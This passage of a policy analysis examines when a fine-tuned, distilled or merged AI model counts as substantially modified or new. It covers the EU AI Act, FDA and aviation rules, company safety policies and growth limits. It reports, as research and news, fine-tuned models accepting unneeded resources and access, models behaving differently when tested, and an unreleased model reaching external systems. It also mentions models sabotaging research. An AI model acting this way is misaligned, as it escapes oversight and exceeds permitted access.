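When CAPA uses the full probabilities, an exact copy of a model can score 0 against the original. Suppose a model gives the right option 70% on every question and each of three wrong options 10%. Its observed and expected agreement with an exact copy are both 0.52, so the score is 0. A rule that treats any model scoring below a fixed threshold as new could therefore classify an untouched copy of an uncertain model as new. Regulators could avoid this by measuring how far the modified model's score falls below the original's score against itself.

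Pacchiardi and colleagues think capability profiles suit general-purpose models better than CAPA does. CAPA depends heavily on the choice of questions, and covering everything such a model can do would take an impractically large set. They see CAPA as more useful for detecting change within one field. CAPA is also limited to multiple-choice questions, which fits poorly with how people use these models. Goel and colleagues set that limit because precise methods for comparing free text are still immature.

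Others have begun to compare how models behave as agents. In *When Agents Look the Same* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model on 200 records of Claude Sonnet 4.5 using tools. They found a gap of 5.9 percentage points between the tuned model's shift towards Claude and its shift towards a model that had not taught it. A regulator assessing a distilled model might want to compare it with both its teacher and the model it started from.

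### Measuring what a model tends to do

The capability profile leaves out a model's tendencies, such as whether it refuses dangerous requests. A company could remove a model's refusals without changing any of the four levels, and the measured distance would be zero. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's risk can change while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding tendencies to the profile but leave this for future work.

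Several projects from 2026 come close to such a test. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes a benchmark that uses identical prompts to compare a fine-tuned model with its starting point on eight kinds of bad behaviour. The benchmark adjusts each change for how much room that behaviour had to increase. *CapTrack* (2026) keeps separate scores for what a model can do, what it will do and how it does it, each relative to the base model.

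The most detailed attempt is *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason before answering, on 6,000 medical questions and answers, varying the share of subtly harmful answers while keeping the number of questions and the amount of training the same. Kaplan then tested, among other things, whether the model would turn down resources and access that its task did not require. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often it turned them down, compared with a version fine-tuned only on correct advice.

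| Harmful share of the training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

No compute threshold could separate these versions, since they all had the same amount of training. A behavioural test run only with reasoning on would also have failed to distinguish the 75% version from the one trained on correct advice, even though the same weights behaved very differently with reasoning off. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a legal test would have to specify the reasoning settings and probably cover both on and off. It would also need to score different behaviours separately. In a preliminary run, Kaplan found that an overall score across seven dimensions did not change even though the scores on some of them clearly had.

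Some models can also tell when someone is testing them. If a modified model behaves like the original during tests and differently elsewhere, the tests will understate the change, and the modifier will escape duties it should have. Kaplan found no sign of this but could not rule it out. Answers to the questions that looked most like tests changed at least as much as answers to the others. Kaplan also cites an experiment in which a misaligned model, after safety training on chat prompts, appeared aligned in chat tests but still misbehaved as an agent. Tests would therefore have to resemble the model's real work, which makes them more expensive.

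### Telling change from noise

Models vary their answers, so two tests of an unchanged model give slightly different results. This is a particular problem for the L1 distance, which ignores the direction of each difference, so the differences add up and never cancel out. If each of the four measured levels shifts by 0.1 between two tests of the same model, the L1 distance is 0.4, and adding more areas to the profile would increase it.

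Kaplan dealt with noise by first comparing the model with itself. On the self-interest questions, two samples from the same version typically differed by about 3 points, but the average difference was 0.6, close to the true value of zero. Kaplan then calculated the smallest change the test would detect 80% of the time. With 30 questions in six wordings each, that change was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, and between 6.5 and 11 points for models whose answers varied more. Halving the detectable change takes four times as many questions.

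An update can raise a model's average accuracy and still make it fail tasks it used to get right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive releases of small Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. In five updates that stayed within a model family, average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 points. But on HumanEval, a programming test, each new version failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 problems its predecessor had solved. When asked to name the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

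Each model answered each question only once, however, so some of these losses may have been due to chance. Cacioli's *Beyond the Mean* (2026) checks for this by asking each version of a model the same 2,000 questions ten times and dividing the change in its success rate on each question by the expected noise. Only a result above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as a real change. If the expected noise were 0.2, a rise from three correct answers in ten to six would score 1.5 and not count, while a rise from three to eight would score 2.5 and count.

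Larger commercial models have the same problem. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports two gaps between older and newer versions, but only one appeared again when the researchers repeated the test. By contrast, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared how strictly different versions of AI models graded essays and found clear changes in all five comparisons, including several between versions of Claude.

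The essay results also point to a problem with the tests themselves, because testers often use an AI model as a judge to score free-text answers. If the judge changes between testing the original and testing the modified version, that may account for the change in score. Kaplan argues that a judge's errors mostly cancel out if the same judge scores both versions. Testers should also keep the computer setup the same. Kaplan's scores for an unmodified model varied by up to 3 points between servers, and Cursor's score for Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual was about 8 points below Moonshot's own. A modifier therefore can't safely compare its model's scores with those published by the original developer. It should test both models itself, which requires access to the original.

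### From measured change to a legal threshold

Regulators could also use behavioural tests to calibrate simpler rules. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose experiments for this purpose on each popular method of modification. If compute or the amount of data predicted the change in a model's capability profile well enough, regulators could convert a threshold for behavioural change into a threshold for compute or data.

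Suppose the experiments showed that the L1 distance grew by 0.25 with every tenfold increase in training data above a million tokens. A behavioural threshold of 1 would then correspond to 10 billion tokens. But if individual runs could differ from the trend by 0.5, some would reach the threshold with only 100 million tokens. The regulator would have to either miss those runs or set a lower token threshold and impose duties on many models that had changed little.

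The right quantity to measure also depends on the modification method. For quantisation, the framework suggests the number of bits per weight and lists compute as inapplicable. Nobody appears to have published the full set of experiments, and the early results give little support for a single rule. *CapTrack* found that the effects of post-training varied between models, and in Kaplan's experiment the content of the data made a difference even though the amount stayed the same.

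Pacchiardi and colleagues leave policymakers to set the behavioural threshold, partly because they lacked data on how many modified models each possible value would cover. They also allow behavioural change to be one criterion among several. A sample report in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) also sets no threshold. It describes a model that recommended urgent care in 29.0% of cases before fine-tuning and 10.8% after, but leaves lawyers to decide whether such a change requires a new legal assessment.

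### Hacker and Holweg's hybrid test

Hacker and Holweg propose a test that needs no numerical threshold for behaviour. They considered treating every fine-tuned model as substantially modified unless thorough testing showed otherwise, but thought this too burdensome for small companies. They also rejected compute alone, because light training can greatly change a model. Their "compute and consequence scanning" test combines a compute threshold with a structured search for risks:

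1. Check whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If it did, the modifier becomes the provider unless it has extensive evidence that the change is insubstantial.
2. Whatever the answer, look for new or greater risks that the modification could cause.
3. If there is a major risk, the modifier becomes the provider, however little compute it used. It takes on the systemic-risk duties only if the change affects systemic risk.

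The search draws on failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that lists the ways a product could fail and ranks them by severity, likelihood and how hard they are to detect. Consequence scanning applies the same analysis to everyone the model might affect. A modification that makes one risk worse can still be insubstantial if it reduces other risks that matter more for the model's purpose. That exception is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which has no single purpose.

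The test also covers changes that leave the weights unchanged. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) notes that prompts and retrieval can alter a deployed model's behaviour, and recommends documenting recurring updates to them. Hacker and Holweg would normally treat such changes as insubstantial, with exceptions such as a prompt that instructs a model to produce hate speech, or retrieval from the files of a nuclear oversight agency. For retrieval, they would make the modifier a provider only where the consequences could be catastrophic, and leave cases such as retrieval from outdated repair manuals to liability law. Even this limited extension is awkward, because it could make a company the provider of a model whose weights it never changed.

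### When is a model entirely new?

Hacker and Holweg distinguish a substantially modified model from an entirely new one, whose developer takes on the full set of duties from the start. They count a model as entirely new if a company trains it from scratch, even if it copies another model's architecture. When a company updates its own model, a different way of reasoning or a different risk profile may make it a new model, but better benchmark scores alone do not. They would also keep the one-third threshold for such updates. The developer in the earlier example that doubled its model's training compute in March 2026 would therefore have a new model, whereas the Commission would treat it as the same one.

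They generally treat distilled models as new too, even when the student closely imitates its teacher. This works for a student trained from random weights, but DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter student was a Llama model fine-tuned on R1's output. If it were classed as distilled, it would be a new model with DeepSeek as its provider, but if it were classed as lightly fine-tuned, it would count as substantially modified only if the scan found a major risk. Pacchiardi and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by treating distillation as a kind of fine-tuning and measuring the result.

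### Applying the test to a medical model

Suppose a company releases Kaplan's 75% version of Qwen as a health chatbot. Training that version took two passes through the 6,000 examples, or about 6 million tokens at 500 tokens per example. If the original model was trained on 18 trillion tokens, as Qwen2.5 was, the one-third threshold would be about 6 trillion tokens, a million times more. The company would therefore not be the provider under a test based on compute alone.

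The scan should give a different result. Bad medical advice can injure people, three-quarters of the training answers contain it, and the errors are subtle enough for users to miss. The company would therefore become the provider and take on a provider's ordinary duties. It would probably not have systemic-risk duties, since bad advice from one small chatbot is unlikely to count as a systemic risk.

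The company could try to show that the danger did not materialise, but the result would depend heavily on the settings it chose. In Kaplan's tests on medical questions, this version gave harmful answers 2% of the time with reasoning on and 42% with it off. The JRC's capability profile would probably show little change in either case, because none of its four areas covers whether a model gives safe advice.

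A scan has one clear advantage over testing because a company can do it before training, once it knows its data and purpose. Test results come too late to show whether a planned project would make the company a provider, though it can still use them when deciding whether to release the model.

However, a scan finds only the risks that somebody thinks of. Before the emergent misalignment experiments, few companies would have listed hostile answers as a risk of training on insecure code. The modifier also judges for itself whether a risk is "major", and has an incentive to say no. A shared list of risks to check, with occasional tests by the regulator, would reduce both problems.

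### The cost to small companies

Pacchiardi and colleagues expect direct testing to be "moderately burdensome". A few hundred chat questions take few resources, but testing agents takes far more. If 180 attempts at software tasks took 93 minutes each, the median in Microsoft's data, they would need about 280 hours of running time for each model, though many could run at once. Frequent updates multiply the work because, as *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) points out, test results for one fine-tuned version do not describe the next. Cursor releases new checkpoints several times a day, so it could not run a long test on each one without slowing its releases.

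Hacker and Holweg would reduce the burden by replacing the current rule, under which modifiers have either all of a provider's duties or none, with duties that depend on how much they change the model. Those who made substantial changes would evaluate the risks before release, in proportion to the change. Others would only scan for consequences and keep records, and small companies could use templates. The original developer could also deposit a reference copy of its model in a voluntary repository, so that anyone could run the same tests on the original and modified versions and see which one caused a fault.

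Another study in the Joint Research Centre collection recommends saving the most expensive safety tests for models that exceed a capability threshold or are meant for high-risk fields. A small model that drafts marketing copy would not need those tests, while the health chatbot could need them because of its use, even though it is no more capable.

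## How do product laws and AI company policies decide when a changed version needs fresh review?

Regulators of medical devices and aircraft have long had to decide which changes to an approved design they need to examine. AI companies have similarly had to decide when to repeat their own safety tests, and some set numerical thresholds. The AI Act also has rules on when a change requires fresh review, but they apply to high-risk AI systems rather than general-purpose models.

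### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

Article 3(23) of the Act, which Pacchiardi and colleagues reproduce, defines a "substantial modification" of an AI system as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the purpose for which the provider had assessed it. A high-risk system modified in this way needs a new conformity assessment. Under Article 25, a company that makes such a change to somebody else's high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on responsibility for it.

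An unplanned change is not substantial if it affects neither compliance nor purpose. A planned change is exempt even if it affects compliance, provided the initial assessment covered it. Article 43(4) applies this exemption to systems that keep learning after release, if the provider determined the changes to the system and its performance in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

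In Ferrario's hospital example, the provider could have documented the nightly retraining and the accuracy it would maintain, and the month of retraining would then have needed no new assessment. If the documentation left out the new fairness constraints and explanations, those changes would still have been unplanned, and the parties would have had to argue about whether they affected compliance.

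Recital 128 seems to set a lower threshold than the article. It calls for a new assessment when a change, such as a new operating system, "may affect" compliance, while the article requires that compliance "is affected". A provider that replaced the operating system and found no difference in its tests would have a good argument under the article that no new assessment is needed, and the article prevails over the recital.

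Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that this definition suits general-purpose models, partly because these models lack an intended purpose. They also think the compliance condition helps little, because it identifies changes that break the rules rather than changes that make a model distinct. They see more promise in the exemption for foreseen changes, particularly for models that keep learning from users.

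### Change plans for medical devices

In the United States, a company that changes a medical device usually needs to make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if the change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. For AI software, this could mean a submission every time the company retrained it. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA express power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The company can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission.

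The FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan have three parts. The first describes the intended changes in enough detail for the company to verify each one. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing updates, including the results a new version must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and in combination.

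Suppose a program looks for collapsed lungs on X-rays from two brands of scanner. Its plan allows the company to retrain it for a third brand if the new version finds at least 92% of cases in a set of test images and raises false alarms on no more than 8% of healthy patients. If the retrained program finds only 90%, the company can't release it under the plan. Adding pneumonia detection would be a new use outside the plan and would need a new submission.

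The company commits to a kind of change and to a test that the result must pass, but it doesn't have to predict how retraining will change the program's weights. The FDA has examined both the kind of change and the test. The AI Act's exemption is weaker in this respect, because providers of many high-risk systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves. Such a provider could write a permissive plan and then approve it.

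Most devices reach the US market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device, called the predicate. If a company changes a device under its plan, the 2022 law still allows only the version that the FDA originally cleared or approved to serve as a predicate. Otherwise, a series of permitted changes could gradually lower the standard for new devices.

### When a changed aircraft needs a new certificate

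Aviation has the closest equivalent to a legal test for a new model, and Williams and colleagues include aircraft modifications in their case studies from other industries. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves each aircraft design with a type certificate. The manufacturer can have later changes added to that certificate, while another company that modifies the aircraft applies for a supplemental certificate for its change. Under section 21.19 of the FAA's regulations, a changed aircraft needs a new type certificate if the change in design, power, thrust or weight is so extensive that the FAA would have to do an almost complete investigation of whether the aircraft complies with the applicable regulations.

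A change below that level can still be "significant" under section 21.101. A changed aircraft must in principle meet the safety standards in force when the manufacturer applies for approval of the change, but a change that isn't significant can be judged by older standards. A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer keeps its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. When deciding whether a change is significant, the FAA must also consider it together with all previous relevant design changes.

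Even when a change is significant, the manufacturer can keep to older standards for parts of the aircraft that the change doesn't affect. It can also keep to them where meeting the newer standards would be impractical or would add little to safety.

The Boeing 737 has changed substantially over 50 years without needing a new certificate. The FAA certified the first version in 1967. Boeing later lengthened the aircraft, gave it new wings and replaced its engines, and the agency approved each generation as an amendment to the original certificate, including the 737 MAX 8 in March 2017. The FAA also accepted that it would be impractical for the MAX to meet all of a newer standard for cockpit alerts.

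The MAX had larger engines, which Boeing mounted higher and further forward. In some conditions they tended to push the nose up, so Boeing added software called MCAS that moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose back down. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit on each movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The software relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings caused MCAS to repeatedly push down the noses of two aircraft. Both crashed, killing 346 people.

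A panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that MCAS was not evaluated as a complete and integrated function in the certification documents. It recommended that regulators examine every change in terms of the whole aircraft, including its crew. It also called for criteria for deciding when an old design can no longer support modern safety standards and needs a new type certificate.

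The old certificate does not fully explain the crashes. A new aircraft could also have had software that depended on one sensor, and the FAA did not fully understand how MCAS had changed. But a substantially complete investigation would have given the agency more chances to ask how the engines, software and pilot training fitted together. The rule already required the FAA to consider earlier changes, so part of the problem was how regulators and Boeing divided the work. A regulator that reviewed only the differences between successive AI models could make the same mistake.

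### Numerical triggers in AI companies' policies

AI developers began to publish safety policies in 2023, after the evaluation organisation METR proposed the idea. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve such policies. They are voluntary, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The early policies stated how much a model could change before the company had to test it again.

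Anthropic (2023) committed to testing a model for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", including during training. It defined effective compute as roughly the amount that would have been needed to train the model if training techniques had not improved. If a developer doubles its compute and uses methods that are three times as efficient, effective compute rises sixfold, while compute as measured under the legal tests would only double.

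In practice, Anthropic planned to estimate effective compute from a model's performance, such as how well it predicted unseen text. Effective compute is therefore partly a measure of behaviour, though it is expressed in units of compute. A distilled student model could have high effective compute despite taking little compute to train, if it performed like a much larger model.

The company also tested every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. It set its warning tests to trigger early, aiming for a sixfold safety margin. Suppose a test would trigger at an effective compute of 10^25, and the danger started at 6 × 10^25. A model just below the first figure would have its next test just below 4 × 10^25, before it became dangerous. The policy also counted dangerous abilities that a model could acquire through further work costing less than 1% as much as its training.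 The original developer therefore had to check in advance for dangerous abilities that other people could add through light modifications. The one-third criterion mostly ignores such modifications.

The other two companies chose different multiples. The beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The three developers had similar concerns but chose twofold, fourfold and sixfold triggers, which suggests that they based the numbers more on judgement than on measurement.

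### Anthropic's revision in 2024

Anthropic's October 2024 *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a comprehensive assessment if a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to receive one. A model met that standard after a fourfold increase in effective compute, the same multiple as in the earlier version, or after six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements, up from three. The official in charge of the policy could also order an assessment earlier.

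Measuring against the last fully assessed model prevented a series of small steps from adding up to a large change without review. Suppose a company releases three successors to that model, each with 1.8 times the effective compute of the one before. Each step is well below the fourfold threshold, but the three models have 1.8, 3.2 and 5.8 times the effective compute of the last fully assessed model, so the third needs an assessment.

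Anthropic measured fine-tuning progress in calendar time because it had no more precise metric for its effect. The new definition of effective compute applied to pre-trained models, so later training was still measured by calendar time. This now looks like a serious limitation of the effective-compute multiple, given how much compute developers put into reinforcement learning.

Anthropic lengthened the interval because of its experience with the first policy. According to its update log, one round of evaluations finished three days late, and staff used the extra time to improve the tests. The company concluded that the three-month interval had made its teams favour frequent testing over thorough testing. It also found that the tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold margin, and that its methods could not confidently predict one. The 2024 policy replaced the margin with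 informal forecasts of how models would improve before the next assessment.

### What the current policies require

None of the three companies still appears to use a multiple of effective compute to decide when to test.

| Policy | Multiple of effective compute | Time | Other trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4 | 3 months | None |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4 | 6 months | An official's discretion |
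| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), July 2026 | None | Report every 3–6 months | A "significantly more capable" model |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than 2 | None | A major algorithmic breakthrough |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | None | None fixed | New frontier models and significant changes |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 | 3 months | None |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | None | None fixed | A material gain in capability |

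Anthropic dropped the fourfold rule when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Under the July version, it publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models every three to six months, whether or not it has released a new one. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already publicly analysed. For a model used only inside the company, it must publish this analysis within 30 days of finding that certain risks significantly exceed those of the models already analysed.

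The company gives no specific reason in the policy's changelog for dropping the multiple. In the document, it says that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, and that fixed lists of safeguards had proved too rigid. This only partly explains the change, because the company could have kept a numerical trigger for testing alongside flexible tests.

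The policy still uses effective compute to illustrate how fast AI is advancing. If developers tripled both their compute and the efficiency of their methods in a year, effective compute would rise ninefold. Anthropic explains that twice that rate of progress would mean an 81-fold increase. Under the old rule, developers would have had to test about every seven and a half months at the ninefold rate and about every four months at the 81-fold rate. A calendar rule keeps the interval the same even if models change more between tests.

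OpenAI gave a clearer reason for revising its approach. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that advances in reasoning could produce new abilities with less training than before, so the company was releasing better models more often. To keep up, it planned to rely on quicker evaluations, with deeper ones from time to time. A rule based on the amount of training would have missed some of the improvements that worried the company.

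OpenAI's 2025 framework covers new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a danger threshold and that existing safeguard reports do not address. It expressly includes distilled models and incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability. It also includes significant changes in how OpenAI offers a model, such as allowing fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding major features. The FRONTIER Act's definition of "substantial modification" uses nearly the same three examples but omits OpenAI's separate provision for updates that make the model itself more capable. That omission may explain why the bill's definition fits retraining so badly.

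OpenAI also uses the phrase "generational model improvement" to describe when AI research would become dangerously fast, and gives the step from o1 to o3 as an example. According to SemiAnalysis, those two models share a base model, so what a company calls a generation can depend much more on a gain in capability than on a new pre-training run.

OpenAI may soon change its rules again. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company had paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared another version of the framework. These steps came after an unreleased model reached external systems during testing. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing framework to give a model its first "Critical" rating for cybersecurity. OpenAI does not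 appear to have replaced the framework by early December.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework calls for a risk assessment when the company first releases a new frontier model externally. A later version of the model needs another assessment if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. The current framework, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), appears to keep this approach. Its main announced change was adding "tracked capability levels" in some areas of risk.

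The new triggers depend on what a model can do, regardless of how little training that took. But words such as "significantly" and "material" let the company decide whether a change qualifies, as "substantially modified" does under SB 53. Companies can also amend these policies easily, and Anthropic's has had nine versions in less than three years.

### Could a regulator approve changes to a model in advance?

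A provider of a general-purpose model could describe the retraining it expects to do, and a regulator could approve that plan along with the original model. But Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that a provider could predict how much a given amount of fine-tuning would change the model. They explain that deep learning developers generally can't be sure of predicting the effects of new data before seeing it. The same is true of most methods for editing a model's knowledge or making it forget something.

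Their doubt is a strong objection to approving a given amount of training. The emergent misalignment experiments support this objection, since two datasets of the same size and with the same insecure code had very different effects. The objection is weaker against a plan like the FDA's, which relies on testing each new version rather than on bounding the effects beforehand. Cursor, for example, could commit to testing each checkpoint for coding ability, refusals and attempts to cheat, and to withholding any that fell short.

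The tests are hard to choose. The maker of the X-ray program can list the ways it might fail patients, but a developer can't do this for everything people ask of a general-purpose model. Such a plan would catch only the dangers somebody had thought of, as would Hacker and Holweg's scan for risks. Advance approval therefore seems best suited to narrow, repeated updates, with periodic broader reviews to look for unexpected effects.

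### Which version should be the baseline?

Both the FDA's predicate rule and Anthropic's 2024 policy compare a changed version with one that has had a full review. The choice of baseline matters most when a model changes often. Suppose a rule allows an update to reduce a model's refusals of dangerous requests by up to 3 percentage points. If each update is compared with the one before, ten updates could reduce refusals by 30 points without a new review. If each is compared with the last fully reviewed version, the developer would need a new review as soon as the total reduction passed 3 points.

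The developer therefore has to keep the reviewed version and be able to run it. Downstream modifiers can do this easily with open weights, but with a closed model they depend on the original developer's cooperation.

Regulators should be able to use a fixed baseline for comparison without keeping the safety standards that applied to it. The 737 was compared with an approved design, but parts of it were also allowed to meet standards from earlier decades. A regulator could compare a new AI model with one it reviewed in 2026 while applying the tests and safeguards of 2028. The EU's grace period for older models temporarily delays newer requirements, since a heavily retrained model keeps its original deadline.

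### A review after a set time

A deadline for fresh review is the easiest trigger to enforce because it requires no estimate of compute or capability. It also catches gradual changes, including better prompts and tools that leave the weights unchanged. The EU's Code of Practice sets a deadline for the most capable models, and every version of Anthropic's policy has included one, although the company has adjusted the interval.

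Time and compute thresholds work badly as the only triggers. Cursor released Composer 2.5 two months after Composer 2, so a six-month rule would not have required a new assessment. A fourfold compute threshold might not have required one either, since the total training compute behind the model had grown by only about 60%. A review would have required a trigger based on the model's behaviour, or an official willing to order one early.

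A short interval between assessments can also lead to hurried tests, as Anthropic found, while a long one lets more changes accumulate. A regulator could ask for quick tests before each release and a full assessment every six months, much as OpenAI combines frequent evaluations with occasional deeper ones. The quick test results would need to be able to trigger a full assessment early. Otherwise, a developer could release several much more capable models before the next full assessment was due.

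## Should fine-tuning, distillation or merging reset the clock on a per-generation limit?

A per-generation limit would go further than the review rules for devices, aircraft and AI models, because it would restrict how capable a developer's next model could be and how soon it could follow. If C is a model's level on an agreed capability scale and t is its release date, a new generation has to meet two conditions:

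C_new − C_previous ≤ G

t_new − t_previous ≥ T

With a cap on the gain (G) of 10 points and a minimum interval (T) of six months, a developer's models could gain at most 20 points a year in the long run.

Both conditions refer to a previous generation, so the rule needs a test for when a modified model starts a new one. If every fine-tuned version counted as a new generation, a developer might have to wait six months to release a simple safety fix. If none did, the developer could keep improving one model without limit. The best default is that a modification resets nothing. Any gain counts against the current generation's existing allowance, and the developer has to wait only when that allowance runs out.

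Nobody appears to have published a complete per-generation limit, or rules for applying one to modified models. The worked examples and recommendations below are therefore original, and arguments from published work are credited to their authors.

### Proposals for growth limits and waiting periods

The closest proposal in Congress is the discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. It would give new powers to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body in the Commerce Department that tests advanced models. According to Hashim and colleagues, CAISI could make each company set and keep to limits on the "rate of growth in capabilities" of its models, or on the resources that go into them. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, and they conclude it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*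 (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, puts more emphasis on incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models.

A limit on the rate of growth doesn't need to define a new model, because CAISI would need only a company's capability level on two dates. However, the draft's wording suggests that companies would set at least some of the bounds themselves, and they might define growth differently. Bounds on inputs such as training compute would be easier to check but less effective. At the pace in Anthropic's illustration of AI progress, a company that never increased its training compute would still triple its effective compute every year.

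Anthropic has adopted a waiting period without a cap. In November 2026 it announced that it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve future AI, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also calls for legislation that sets speed limits on this process. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Amodei's proposed legal wait is 60 to 90 days.

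The effect of such a wait depends on what counts as a new frontier model. If only a new pre-training run counted, Anthropic could train an existing model with reinforcement learning for months and then use the result for research without waiting. If every clearly more capable version counted, the wait would apply much more often.

Cursor's Composer 2.5 came out 60 days after Composer 2. If a 14-day wait had run from the release of Composer 2, Cursor could have used that model for the remaining 46 days to help build Composer 2.5. With a 60-day wait, it could not have used Composer 2 for this at all.

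In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest a longer wait. Under one option, companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. They expect this to slow the growth of AI capabilities and delay the point when models could sabotage research or align their successors with themselves.

The date a model finished training is clear if the developer trains it only once, but Cursor updates Composer several times a day. If the nine months ran from the end of pre-training, a version that Cursor had retrained that morning could qualify. Giving every saved checkpoint its own date would be safer, because Cursor could then use a nine-month-old copy for research but not the latest one.

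Another option from Lifland and colleagues is to regulate how companies divide their computing power. Auditors would have to check what the computers were doing, but they wouldn't have to decide whether a model was new. A company might have to use at least 70% of its computing power to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety work whose code and results it publishes, leaving at most 5% for anything else. The government would track progress with a single measure, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and would adjust the shares if models improved too quickly.

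### Two meanings of "reset"

A modification could reset a per-generation limit by starting a new waiting period, which would make the limit stricter by delaying the next generation. A reset could also make the limit looser, if the cap on the next gain started from the modified model's level.

Suppose a rule sets a cap of 10 points and an interval of six months. It allows updates during the interval if they stay within the cap. A developer releases a model at level 100 on 1 January and a fine-tuned version at level 106 on 1 April.

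| What the April update resets | Earliest date for the next generation | Highest level allowed on that date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1 July | 110 |
| The waiting period only | 1 October | 110 |
| The allowance only | 1 July | 116 |
| Both | 1 October | 116 |

If every update brought a fresh allowance, the cap would soon have little effect. Five monthly updates of 6 points each, from February to June, would take the model to 130 before the first interval had ended. Restarting the waiting period with each update would not prevent this, because it would delay only the next generation and the developer could keep releasing updates.

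If each modification restarted the waiting period without granting a fresh allowance, a developer that fixed a fault every month would never reach the end of its wait. It would therefore have a reason to leave faults unfixed or to save the fixes for its next big release.

If the update resets nothing, it uses 6 of the 10 points, and the developer can use the other 4 at any time. The developer gets a new allowance only when the interval has ended and it has released a new generation.

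### Splitting a large change into small ones

Developers could also try to avoid a limit by splitting one large modification into several small ones. Suppose a law uses the EU's one-third criterion to decide when a modified model is new, and a developer modifies a model five times, each time using 30% of all the training compute behind the previous version. The total training compute behind the final version is 1.3^5, or about 3.7, times the original.

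The table compares the compute added since three possible baselines. It assumes that a regulator fully reviews any version that exceeds one-third of the last reviewed model's compute, and that this version then becomes the new reviewed baseline.

| Version | Total compute (original = 1) | Added since the previous version | Added since the last reviewed model | Added since the original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
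| 1 | 1.30 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 1.69 | 30% | 69% (review) | 69% |
| 3 | 2.20 | 30% | 30% | 120% |
| 4 | 2.86 | 30% | 69% (review) | 186% |
| 5 | 3.71 | 30% | 30% | 271% |

If each version is compared only with the previous one, no version ever counts as a new model. Under a comparison with the original, the version at the second step counts as new, but the original is a poor baseline after that because every later version would also exceed one-third. Even a few minutes of further training would then produce another new model.

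The last fully reviewed model is the best baseline for deciding when to review again. It triggers a review for the second and fourth versions but not for the smaller changes in between. But if each review also gave the developer a new allowance under the per-generation limit, the developer could ask for frequent reviews and raise its baseline every time. The baseline for the limit should therefore move only when the interval ends, however many reviews the developer has had.

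The same problem arises if the law measures capability directly. Under a cap of 10 points, five updates of 4 points each would all pass if each were compared with the previous version, although the model would have gained 20 points in total. If each were instead compared with the model's level at the start of the interval, the third update would bring the gain to 12 points and the developer would have to hold it back.

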